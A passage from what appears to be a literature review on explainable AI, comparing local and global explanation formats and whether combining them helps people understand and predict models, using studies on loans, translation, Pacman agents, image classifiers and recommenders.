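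| Help before the test | SHAP scores | One-feature curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also provides another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy also rose on the four answerable questions, by about 13 points with the full chatbot for both kinds of explanation. This suggests that people had not just started answering "cannot tell" more often, which would have improved their scores only on the unanswerable questions. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra practice.

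Xuan and colleagues measured whether people read explanations correctly, which is only part of predicting what a model will do. A clerk who knows that Maria's scores apply only to Maria will avoid some wrong predictions about the next applicant, but she still needs information that helps her predict correctly. The limited chatbot taught people what not to infer without giving them that information. For SHAP scores, people who used it rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did.

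### When the model writes its own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which, unlike feature scores, can state a general rule. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

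Chen and colleagues measured how often the expectations people formed from a model's explanation of one answer matched its other answers. They tested models including GPT-4 on factual questions and on judgments about which of two replies people would prefer. The explanations often led to wrong expectations, and more plausible explanations were no more reliable. Training a model to give explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily help users predict its answers.

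Their score measures how often an explanation's implications are correct, but not how much the explanation adds to what a reader would have guessed without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this by comparing forecasts made with and without an explanation.

Research of this kind often uses another language model as the reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can predict answers without using the explanation. For the question about penguins, it may predict "no" because penguins can't fly, while a person who took the explanation seriously would predict "yes". These tests also show the explanation alongside the altered question, so even a person who did well on them might not remember enough to predict the model's answers the next day.

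### Learning where a translator fails

People who use a translation system need to know when it is likely to be wrong more than they need to predict its exact words. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game played by 45 people with varying knowledge of French. Each of the 16 rounds had a spoken French passage, an English translation by the speech system Whisper, and a question about the passage. Players could replace any sentence of the translation with a professional one before a separate AI used the translation to answer the question.

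Players earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with points deducted for each sentence they replaced, and lost 6 for a wrong answer. In 11 of the rounds, the machine translation contained an error that would lead to a wrong answer. Someone who never replaced a sentence would finish with −6 points, and someone who replaced every sentence would finish with 0. To do well, players had to learn which sentences the system was likely to have mistranslated.

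One group saw only the translation, another also saw the system's French transcript of the audio, and a third saw highlighting on parts of the translation that another program had marked as errors.

| | No explanation | Transcript | Highlighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Average final score | 46.9 | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Score of players with intermediate French | 30.0 | 56.7 | 34.1 |
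| Score of players with fluent French | 71.0 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to replace whatever was highlighted, whether or not it affected the question. Han and colleagues conclude that highlighting encouraged over-reliance and did little to improve players' mental models. They recommend transcripts instead, which significantly helped players with intermediate French. That result comes from 5 players without explanations and 6 with transcripts. Fluent players did worse with transcripts than without, perhaps because they read the text instead of listening carefully to the audio.

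Players who knew enough French improved with practice. Their scores tended to rise over the 16 rounds, and they got better at spotting incomplete or unnatural sentences and errors caused by unclear speech. They had more trouble learning that the system did worse on sport than on science, a pattern that no single translation could reveal. Players with only basic French did not clearly improve. The explanations stayed on the screen throughout, so the game doesn't show what players could have done without them.

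## What direct comparisons of the two formats found

To find out which format works better, researchers have to give comparable people the same model and vary only the explanation. Few have done this, and most of those who did measured people's decisions or opinions, not how well they predicted what the model would do. The models were also small, and nearly all used tables of data, such as incomes or blood tests.

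### Agreeing with an AI that is right

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from two earlier experiments. In one, 146 people judged loan applications with advice from a random forest of 100 trees. In the other, 96 people screened job applicants with advice from a different tree-based model. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and one explanation. Some got a local explanation, which scored the current applicant's features. Others got what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation, meaning rules or a description of how the model behaves.

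The main analysis covers 1,066 decisions on which the AI was right. The odds that a person also decided correctly were 1.46 times as high with local explanations. For a typical participant, the published estimates imply these percentages:

| AI's confidence | Correct with model-centric explanation | Correct with local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The AI's confidence mattered more than the explanation, since high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision.

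When the AI is right, however, deciding correctly is the same as agreeing with it, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would score very well on this measure. Suppose clerks with local explanations accept 85% of a model's recommendations, whether right or wrong, while clerks with rules accept 75% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The local explanations would score higher on this measure, even though clerks using them accept wrong recommendations as often as right ones.

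| | Local explanations | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right | 85% | 75% |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 15% | 40% |
| Correct overall, if the AI is right half the time | 50% | 57.5% |
| Correct overall, if the AI is right 80% of the time | 71% | 68% |

Which format works better depends on how many errors the researchers include. In the loan experiment, half of the recommendations included were wrong, although the model got about 83% of its test cases right.

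Cau and Spano also analysed 133 decisions on which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The effect of the explanation depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored low, 28% copied the AI's mistake with a model-centric explanation and 11% with a local one. Among people who scored high, 17% copied it with a model-centric explanation and 24% with a local one. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may have used the feature scores to convince themselves that the AI was right.

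This reversal is weak evidence. If the 133 decisions divided evenly among the four groups, each percentage is based on about 33 decisions, and the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the study's own table of estimates, which implies changes in the same direction for the hiring task but far higher rates. In that table, copying fell from about 81% to 62% among people who scored low and rose from 67% to 80% among those who scored high. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the original report on the loan experiment, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who scored low and high on the trait.

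The loan task did not compare a global format with a local one, because its model-centric explanation was an anchor, which is also local. This task supplied 472 of the 1,066 decisions in the main analysis. Only the hiring task included something like a global summary, and Cau and Spano do not report its results separately. The advantage they found could come from the hiring task, or it could mean that feature scores persuade people more than anchors do. In the original loan study, which had 288 participants and also tested the AI without explanations, feature scores did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions.

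### A larger experiment found no difference

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) used a clearer contrast and many more people. The researchers ran the same experiment twice, with 800 participants and then with 711. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. After seeing the prediction of a tree-based model that was right about 79% of the time, they could revise their estimates. One group saw a SHAP bar chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall. Another saw a LIME chart of the features that mattered for the current couple. A third saw no explanation.

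The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{AI's prediction} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A score of 0 means keeping the first estimate, and 1 means adopting the AI's prediction. Someone who first estimated 40%, saw the AI predict 80% and settled on 60% would score 0.5.

Reliance did not differ significantly between the two formats in either experiment, and the margins of error rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Neither format made people's final estimates more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. The global chart increased reliance slightly in the first experiment but not in the second. Telling people after each case whether the couple had gone on a second date increased reliance more, and did so in both experiments.

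These results count against the idea that one format is generally better for decisions. But the global explanation was only a ranking of features, so the experiments provide little evidence about rules, which also state cutoffs.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared similar formats on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other, 561 predicted which kind of tree dominated an area of forest. The global format showed how important each feature was to the model overall, and the local one showed how much each feature contributed to the model's current prediction. Other groups saw similar past cases, changes that would alter the model's prediction, or no explanation. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then with the model's advice.

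According to Ahn and colleagues' summary, no format helped people judge when to trust the forest model. Two of the four helped modestly with the reoffending model, whose subject most people in a pilot study said they knew more about. Cau and Spano report that in a later version of the study, the local contributions met more of the researchers' criteria than the other formats did when people knew something about the subject. This makes sense, because readers need such knowledge to recognise a bad reason, and far more people have an opinion on whether a defendant's age should count than know how soil relates to where spruce trees grow.

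### Readers of a whole tree made more mistakes about it

A small decision tree should be the best case for a global format, since a list of its rules describes the model exactly. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, using models that predicted coronary heart disease. They expected global explanations to give patients a better understanding.

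The analysis covered 49 people, each of whom saw both formats. The local explanation put one path through a decision tree into words. For example, a patient called Mr Bender was at high risk of heart disease because he was not a healthy weight and drank more than a certain amount. The global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and showed which one applied to the patient. Each format came in an easy and a hard version. The hard versions used larger trees, and their rules included conditions that people might not expect to raise the risk.

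Before and after each explanation, people chose the features that they thought influenced the prediction. The researchers compared their later choices, *V*, with the features in the explanation, *C*, and calculated the error as

$$D = \frac{d(V, C)}{N},$$

where *d* counts the features on which the two disagree and *N* is the number of features. People also rated each explanation, and the table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

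| | Local, easy | Global, easy | Local, hard | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| The explanation is too long | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Features chosen wrongly | 7% | 19% | 13% | 30% |

People felt equally able to predict the model's behaviour with either format, although the local explanation showed them only one path through the tree. They found the global explanations wordier and made more than twice as many mistakes about them, but most people still liked them. Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped the participants by their ratings and errors, and found that 11 strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones and 22 leaned towards global ones.

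People who read global explanations had higher error rates, but they also faced a harder test. If the bank gave its clerks the same test, a local explanation of Maria's refusal would mention only her debts, so a clerk who chose only "debts" would get a perfect score without knowing that the model also uses income. A clerk who had read all three rules would have to choose debts, income and time in the job, and would lose a third of the marks for forgetting one. The wording of the task made this worse by asking which features might influence *this patient's* risk, so someone who read the whole list and sensibly chose only the features in the patient's own rule would also lose marks.

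The wording caused some of the mistakes. The explanations used "even if" for conditions that seemed to count against the prediction, as in "even if not a heavy smoker". In the hard versions, about half or more of the participants left out the features that followed this phrase, apparently because they took it to mean that those features did not matter. People also confused the different measures of cholesterol. Both problems could affect any format, but a longer text gives readers more chances to make these mistakes.

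The study therefore shows that people can like a global explanation without absorbing all of it, but not that local explanations taught them more about the model. Having every participant predict the risk of new patients would have compared the formats on equal terms.

### Spotting one unfair decision

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked which format helps people notice unfair treatment. They trained a simple model to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend from their race, age, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. For some defendants, changing only their race would have changed the prediction. The researchers trained a second version on data they had altered to reduce racial bias.

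Each of 160 crowd workers saw one of four styles of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the predictions depended on the defendant's race.

| Style | Scope | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | How strongly each feature pushes the model's predictions up or down |
| Demographic | Global | The share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome |
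| Sensitivity | Local | Changes to this defendant that would alter the prediction |
| Case-based | Local | The share of similar past defendants who had the predicted outcome |

People rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than other predictions, and this gap was larger with the two local explanation styles than with the global ones. The gap differed most clearly between the sensitivity and influence styles. The other differences between local and global styles were weaker and not statistically significant at the usual level.

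The sensitivity style had a built-in advantage. Its explanations stated that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white, which is the kind of unfairness the study tested. The influence style showed that race counted, but readers had to work out for themselves that this defendant was close enough to the cutoff for race to decide the outcome. The sensitivity style's advantage is still real for someone reviewing individual decisions, who may not have time to work this out.

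About a third of the participants thought it was fair to use race in such predictions or had no strong view. These participants did not rate the model trained on the original data as less fair than the corrected one. Global explanations also had the unwelcome effect of making people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) found a similar preference for case-specific information among experts who discussed explanations of credit decisions under the EU's data protection law. The experts thought a global SHAP chart was misleading and did not help them understand the decision. They said it did not refer to the customer's own case, so a customer could not use it to argue that they were creditworthy.

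### Do global explanations suit tables better than text?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain the conflicting results by the type of task. They propose that global explanations help when people reason from data, because nobody can tell from a table of numbers how much each one should count. When people work with text or images, they can check the source themselves, as when a doctor looks at the part of a scan that the AI has circled or a moderator reads a comment it has flagged. They argue that a global explanation only adds to the workload in such tasks.

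The idea is plausible, but its support comes from four studies, and some of them do not fit. Two supposedly favour global explanations. One of these, by Dodge and colleagues, found that local styles were better at exposing unfair decisions. The other is by Wang and Yin, and Ziadeh and Knoche cite it elsewhere in the survey as evidence that global explanations had no effect. The speed-dating experiment is supposedly one of the two studies that used text, but its participants saw ages, ratings and a score for shared interests, and the survey's own table classes its data as quantitative.

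The remaining study, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), used text. In it, 240 people wrote keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects abusive comments. Adding a list of the model's most common keywords to local explanations did not help them. One study of text cannot establish a difference between text and tables, particularly when the people who got the global list also got local explanations.

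Ziadeh and Knoche also argue for the opposite view. People who work through many texts or images get tired and start to look only at what the AI has highlighted. They then need to know what it tends to miss, and they can't learn that from an explanation of a single output. A radiologist might therefore benefit more from a description of the kinds of findings the AI tends to miss than from a ranking of its features.

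Ziadeh and Knoche also suggest that people who know the subject rely more on global explanations, because they can judge a single case from the raw data. They cite Wang and Yin for this, but Cau and Spano interpret the later version of that study as favouring a local format for people with some knowledge. The two interpretations may concern different people, since crowd workers who have opinions about crime are not experts in it, and a judge or probation officer might use the explanations differently.

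### Why the comparisons disagree

Researchers do not use the labels in the same way. The table shows what participants saw under each.

| Study | Global or "model-centric" | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Cau and Spano, loans | An anchor for the current application | Feature scores for the current application |
| Cau and Spano, hiring | Rules or a description of the model's behaviour | Feature scores for the current applicant |
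| Ahn and colleagues | A ranking of features | Feature scores for the current couple |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | All the rules for high risk, and the one that applied | The rule that applied |
| Dodge and colleagues | Feature weights, or statistics about past defendants | Changes that would alter the prediction, or similar cases |

A ranking of features and a full list of rules are both global summaries, but rules might help people even if rankings do not. Local explanations vary just as much. A sentence such as "Race changed the outcome" is much easier to use than a column of scores.

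The formats also gave people different amounts of information. In the heart disease study, the global explanation included everything in the local one and added to it, so any difference in results could be due to length instead of scope. In the speed-dating experiments, both groups saw a bar chart, but the global chart was the same for every couple, so people may have stopped looking at it. The local chart changed each time. Researchers could make the formats more comparable by giving both groups the same reading time or by matching the number of facts in each format.

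The question participants are asked can determine which format does better. When Lakkaraju and colleagues asked about whole groups of patients, people preferred rules to LIME. The local styles did better when Dodge and colleagues asked about the fairness of single decisions. Both results could hold for the same clerk, who might want Maria's feature scores when talking to Maria and the bank's rules when planning next month's work.

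The choice of participants may also hide a difference between the two formats, because people who rush or don't care may ignore both. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche examined tested a system on the experts it was meant for. Many of the others used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the decisions. In the heart disease study, 82% of participants were aged 18 to 30, while the patients in the examples were at least 60.

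Finally, in the experiments on loans, hiring and speed dating, the AI's answer was on the screen when people made their final decisions. They did not need to predict it and could do well by judging the applicant or couple themselves. But a clerk who tells a customer over the phone whether an application is likely to succeed may have to predict the model's answer from her mental model of it. None of the results above measure how well either format prepares her to do that.

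## Whether giving both formats helps

A designer might give people both formats, since neither has clearly proved better and they provide different information. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, point out that a local explanation doesn't show how a system behaves in other situations. A selection of the system's behaviour shows how it acts but not what information it used to decide.

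Clerks at the bank could also use a summary to choose which cases' explanations to look up. The first rule predicts that the model will reject all 300 applicants with heavy debts, but it approves 15 of them. A clerk who looked up the feature scores for those 15 might find that most have very high incomes, and would then know when to expect an exception. The clerk would need both formats, because the rules don't give the reason for the exceptions and the feature scores alone wouldn't show that these 15 cases were unusual.

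The argument against giving both formats is that two explanations take longer to read and may seem to disagree. Maria's feature scores take off 5 points for her short time in the job, but the rule that applies to her mentions only debts. Both are correct, because the rule gives a condition that is nearly always enough for a refusal, while the scores compare Maria with the average applicant. A clerk who doesn't know this may decide that one of them is wrong. The two explanations do conflict for the 15 exceptions, where the rule implies a refusal and the scores explain an approval, so clerks with both formats have to tell real conflicts from apparent ones.

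### Better clips helped more than heat maps

Huber and colleagues tested summaries combined with saliency maps, using three agents that played Pacman. One agent learned from the game's normal points, one got rewards only for eating power pills, and one got an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Each of the 133 participants watched a five-clip summary of each agent. The clips showed either random moments or moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied moments when the agent's choice matters most. Half of the participants also saw the saliency maps, heat maps that highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's choice. The maps are made by dividing the network's output among its neurons, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

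In the first task, participants selected up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained a point for each correct object and lost half a point or a full point for each wrong one. They also described the strategy in their own words. In the second task, they chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips with maps |
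|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for choosing objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the first task, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Better clips significantly improved scores in the first task, with or without maps. In the second task, the improvement was significant only without maps. Maps did not significantly improve any score in the table. Their most promising result was an increase from 54% to 65% when people had random clips (*p* = 0.062). With random clips, people who had maps did worse at choosing objects, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so they don't report whether this drop was significant.

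The maps may have helped people describe the agents. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, those who also saw maps averaged 2.13 points for their written descriptions and those who didn't averaged 1.50, although this difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). People who saw maps more often noticed that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pacman, while people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips more often identified the agents' goals. This fits the argument that the two formats give different information.

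Huber and colleagues conclude that their results support combining the formats, since the group given both scored highest. But that group beat the one given HIGHLIGHTS clips alone by only 0.05 points on one main measure and one percentage point on the other.

The maps were also hard to use. Participants had to follow moving highlights in a video, and they mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers in the first task. Widely spread attention meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought it was the sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information. The 17 participants in the second task who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the maps, but each group had only four or five of them, so the evidence is weak.

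### A local explanation always comes with a choice of case

Huber and colleagues did not include a group that saw only local explanations, because their method makes such a group impossible. A saliency map explains what an agent did at a particular moment, so someone has to choose which moments to show. They argue that every study of local explanations involves such a choice, usually unstated, and that it can strongly affect what people learn. In their own study, the choice of moments mattered more than whether people saw saliency maps.

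This makes other studies of local explanations harder to interpret. According to Huber and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues chose meaningful moments by hand for their study of a game-playing agent. This choice may have produced some of the benefit that the study attributed to local explanations. Random selection doesn't avoid the problem, because it mostly shows people routine behaviour.

At work, a person's job often determines which explanations they see. Suppose one of the bank's clerks handles only complaints from refused applicants. Of the 490 people the model refuses, 285 have heavy debts, so about 58% of the explanations she reads concern such people, though they make up only 30% of all applicants. She never sees an explanation for the 510 approvals. Even if she fully understands every explanation she reads, she may overestimate how often the model refuses people and know little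 about what it takes to be approved. Giving her the three rules would correct this without changing the cases she handles.

Rules also make it easier to separate the effects of the two formats. A summary made of clips determines which cases participants see, so removing it also changes the local explanations. With rules, researchers could show every participant the same 20 applicants and vary only whether they also got the rules, the feature scores, both or neither.

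### Reward bars worked where heat maps had not

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the saliency maps with a local explanation that they expected people to find easier. Reward decomposition splits an action's Q-value, the future reward that the agent expects from it, into named parts. The agent learns a separate estimate *Q<sub>c</sub>* for each kind of reward *c*, then chooses the action with the largest sum:

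$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent driving on a motorway gets rewards for speed, for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane. At one moment, its estimates for two possible actions are as follows.

| Action | Speed | Changing lanes | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 40 | 12 | 3 | 55 |
| Move right | 26 | 20 | 5 | 51 |

The agent speeds up. The totals show only that the estimated reward is slightly higher for this action. The separate estimates show that speeding up should earn 14 more points for speed and a total of 10 fewer on the other two rewards. A bar chart of these numbers lets people see which reward led to the choice.

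Septon and colleagues tested the bars with 127 people who studied four driving agents and 159 who studied three Pacman agents. As in the earlier study, some participants saw random moments and others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. People without bars watched short clips, while people with bars saw still images. Participants then compared the agent's possible goals in pairs and judged which one the agent gave more weight to, or whether it weighted both equally.

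The bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS moments worked better than random ones in Pacman, but not in the driving game. Bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments did not do significantly better overall than bars with random moments in either game.

Giving both formats may have helped when an agent's preferences were nearly equal. Septon and colleagues cite two such agents, a driver that valued speed somewhat more than changing lanes and a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pellets.

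| Correct answers | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments | Random moments with bars | HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

This is weak evidence, because it comes from two of the seven agents and the margins of error for the driver overlap. For the Pacman agent, the combination did no better than HIGHLIGHTS moments alone, and no better than guessing among the three possible answers to each question.

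The bars had several advantages over saliency maps. The agent could be chasing a highlighted ghost or avoiding it, but a tall bar labelled "eating ghosts" is hard to misread. The bars also show estimates that the agent actually uses to choose its actions, while a map computed afterwards may misrepresent how the network works. Finally, the bars were shown with a still image, which people had time to study.

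However, the test also favoured the bars, because participants had to identify which reward an agent prioritised and the bars showed the agent's expected rewards. For the Pacman agents, the researchers had worked out the correct answers partly from the Q-values. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, leaving little for HIGHLIGHTS to add. Participants were not asked to predict what an agent would do next, either in this study or in the one with saliency maps.

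### Combining two local explanations

Researchers found a larger benefit when they combined two local explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the driving game again and added a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In the video, a red car splits off from the agent's green one, and the viewer watches both for a few seconds. The algorithm chose moments when the two paths led to very different prospects for the agent. In one study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation, and in another, 49 people tried all three local versions.

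| Preferences identified correctly | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen moments only | 31% | – |
| With alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| With reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| With both | 64% | 63% |

The bars show what the agent expected to gain and the video shows what it would have done otherwise, so each may help people interpret the other. When shown alone, the bars covered only the agent's chosen action, but the combined version appears to have shown bars for both actions, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may also have helped, but this can't explain the first study's result.

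A further experiment used randomly chosen moments, which were less informative. People given either explanation alone did worse than a coin toss, but people given both still did better. This supports the point that the choice of cases matters, although a good enough explanation may partly make up for a poor choice.

Every group saw the same kind of summary, so these results don't show that people benefit from having both a global and a local format. They do show that extra information doesn't always overwhelm people. In Anderson and colleagues' study, by contrast, people given two local explanations predicted some of the agent's moves less accurately than any other group did. Even in the 2023 experiments, many people didn't enjoy the extra information, and 26 of the 49 participants who tried all three versions ranked the combination last.

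### Local scores helped people predict an image classifier

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies combining both formats to test prediction. In the study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners saw 40 pictures and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". The explanations used concepts that people can recognise, such as "striped", "horse shape" and "savannah", instead of pixels.

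To measure the effect of stripes, the method starts with example pictures that have stripes and others that don't. It finds a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. One version of the score then compares the network's output before and after removing some of the concept:

$$\text{score} = h(a) - h(a - \lambda v)$$

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers that the picture produces, *h* converts them into the probability of "zebra", and λ sets how much of the concept to remove. If removing the stripes lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, their score is 0.6. That score is a local explanation, and the average score over many pictures of zebras is a global one, so people can compare the two directly.

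All participants got some basic facts about the classifier, including its accuracy and a few sample predictions.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global scores | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local scores | 23 | 82% |

The global scores alone did not help and may have done slight harm. Adding local scores clearly helped, and participants who saw both also agreed more with one another about what the classifier would do. Schrouff and colleagues note that the test suited local explanations because it asked about single pictures, many of them unusual.

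The study has no group with local scores alone, so it can't show that people needed both. If such a group had also scored 82%, adding the global scores would have made no difference to the result. Some participants did report using the global scores, for example by giving more weight to a local score for "animal" than to one for "colour" because "animal" mattered more to the classifier overall.

A more serious problem is that people could see the local scores for the picture whose label they were predicting. For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored about zero, which strongly hinted that the classifier would not answer "zebra". Hase and Bansal hid explanations during their forward test to prevent this. The 82% therefore shows that people could read the scores, but not that they had learned to predict the classifier's label for a new picture without seeing its scores.

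The local scores also helped less when the classifier was wrong. On pictures it labelled correctly, people with both formats predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 66% for people without explanations. On the 11 pictures it labelled wrongly, the figures were 74% and 68%, and chance could explain that difference.

In the study of abusive comments described earlier, adding a global list of keywords to local explanations did not help. Neither study had all four groups, but together they give little reason to think that a global list of scores adds much when people already have a local explanation. A set of rules might add more.

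### Two small studies of research recommendations

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports studies that included groups given global explanations, local explanations, or both. The studies used a system that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that most influenced a user's recommendations, and the local explanation gave two to four terms for a single paper.

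In the first study, 30 researchers tried to improve their own recommendations. Half used both formats together, and half used each format separately. None of the differences between the formats was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Before correction, people with both formats felt more able to explain how the system should change than people with either one alone. Participants rated their own confidence, and no one checked whether their explanations were right.

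The second study gave another 30 researchers a fixed set of recommendations. They had to spot irrelevant papers and predict which of three new papers the system would rank last. No main result was significant, even without correction. In particular, people with both formats did not predict the system's ranking significantly better than people with one.

Radensky and colleagues found a possible drawback to giving both formats. On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people with both formats took longer to judge the recommended papers than people with either one alone. They also took longer than people with only the global explanation to identify the paper that the system would wrongly rank last. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, which included only 22 participants. They found no such difference on the other topic, and a follow-up study did not confirm the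 findings.

People given both formats may also neglect one of them. In the first study, participants with both formats opened an average of 2.7 local explanations, compared with 9.3 for participants who had only local ones. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one said this about the global explanation. The layout may partly explain this, because people with both formats had to open local explanations one at a time, while the local-only group could open them all at once.

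The same study suggests that people want the two explanations to match. The system varied the terms in its local explanations to give users more chances to correct it. People who could also see the global list wanted less of this variety, although this result was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. After reading that "coronavirus" dominates the recommendations, someone may find it odd when an explanation of one paper omits the word.

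### Showing the second explanation on request

Designers could reduce the reading by showing one explanation first and the other only when a user asks. Huber and colleagues plan to start with a summary of an agent's behaviour and offer saliency maps on request, with text explaining how to read them. Amitai and colleagues also suggest letting people control how much they see. At the bank, clerks could keep the three rules on the screen and open an applicant's feature scores when needed, though judging by the recommender study, they might rarely do so. The software could instead display the scores automatically whenever the model's decision contradicts a rule, since the rules can't explain those decisions.

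*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compared presenting explanations one after another with presenting them all together. All 20 participants, half of them novices, received two kinds of global explanation and a local one. The researchers set out to measure usability and satisfaction. Because everyone received both formats, the study can't show whether both are better than one.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. In this study, 196 people judged classifiers of handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of where a classifier was uncertain across the whole dataset, along with individual digits that were easy or hard for it to classify. Any difference between the groups could come from the map, the digits or both.

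Experts also disagree about whether to give both formats. Some experts who discussed credit decisions in *The explanation dialogues* proposed combining global and local explanations, while another preferred to give customers only local explanations in words.

### Guides written by a language model

If two charts are too much to interpret, a language model could explain them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol seven explanation charts, four local and three global, along with background on each model. They had it write a short guide to each chart. The 128 participants saw every chart both with and without its guide.

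The study measured perceived understanding and trust. After each chart, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 without the guides and 3.96 with them, with about the same improvement for local and global charts. Trust in the model's prediction also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01. The study didn't test actual understanding by having participants predict an output or answer a factual question about a chart, so the guides may have made people feel better informed without improving their ability to predict what the model would do. Chromik and colleagues had found that people rated their own understanding lower after seeing how poorly they had done on a prediction test.

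Some of the increase in trust may have had little to do with understanding the charts. One guide explained a heat map of a circuit board and added that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after learning this, even without understanding the heat map. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with guides, a difference that was not statistically significant, so many may have skimmed the guides.

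Each page in the experiment had only one chart, so the results don't show whether a guide would help people use two formats together. A guide might be more useful with two formats than with one. In Maria's case, it could explain why her feature scores include her time in the job when the bank's rule does not, and warn the clerk when the rule and the model's decision really conflict. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to hide the explanations and ask people to predict the model's decisions on new applicants.
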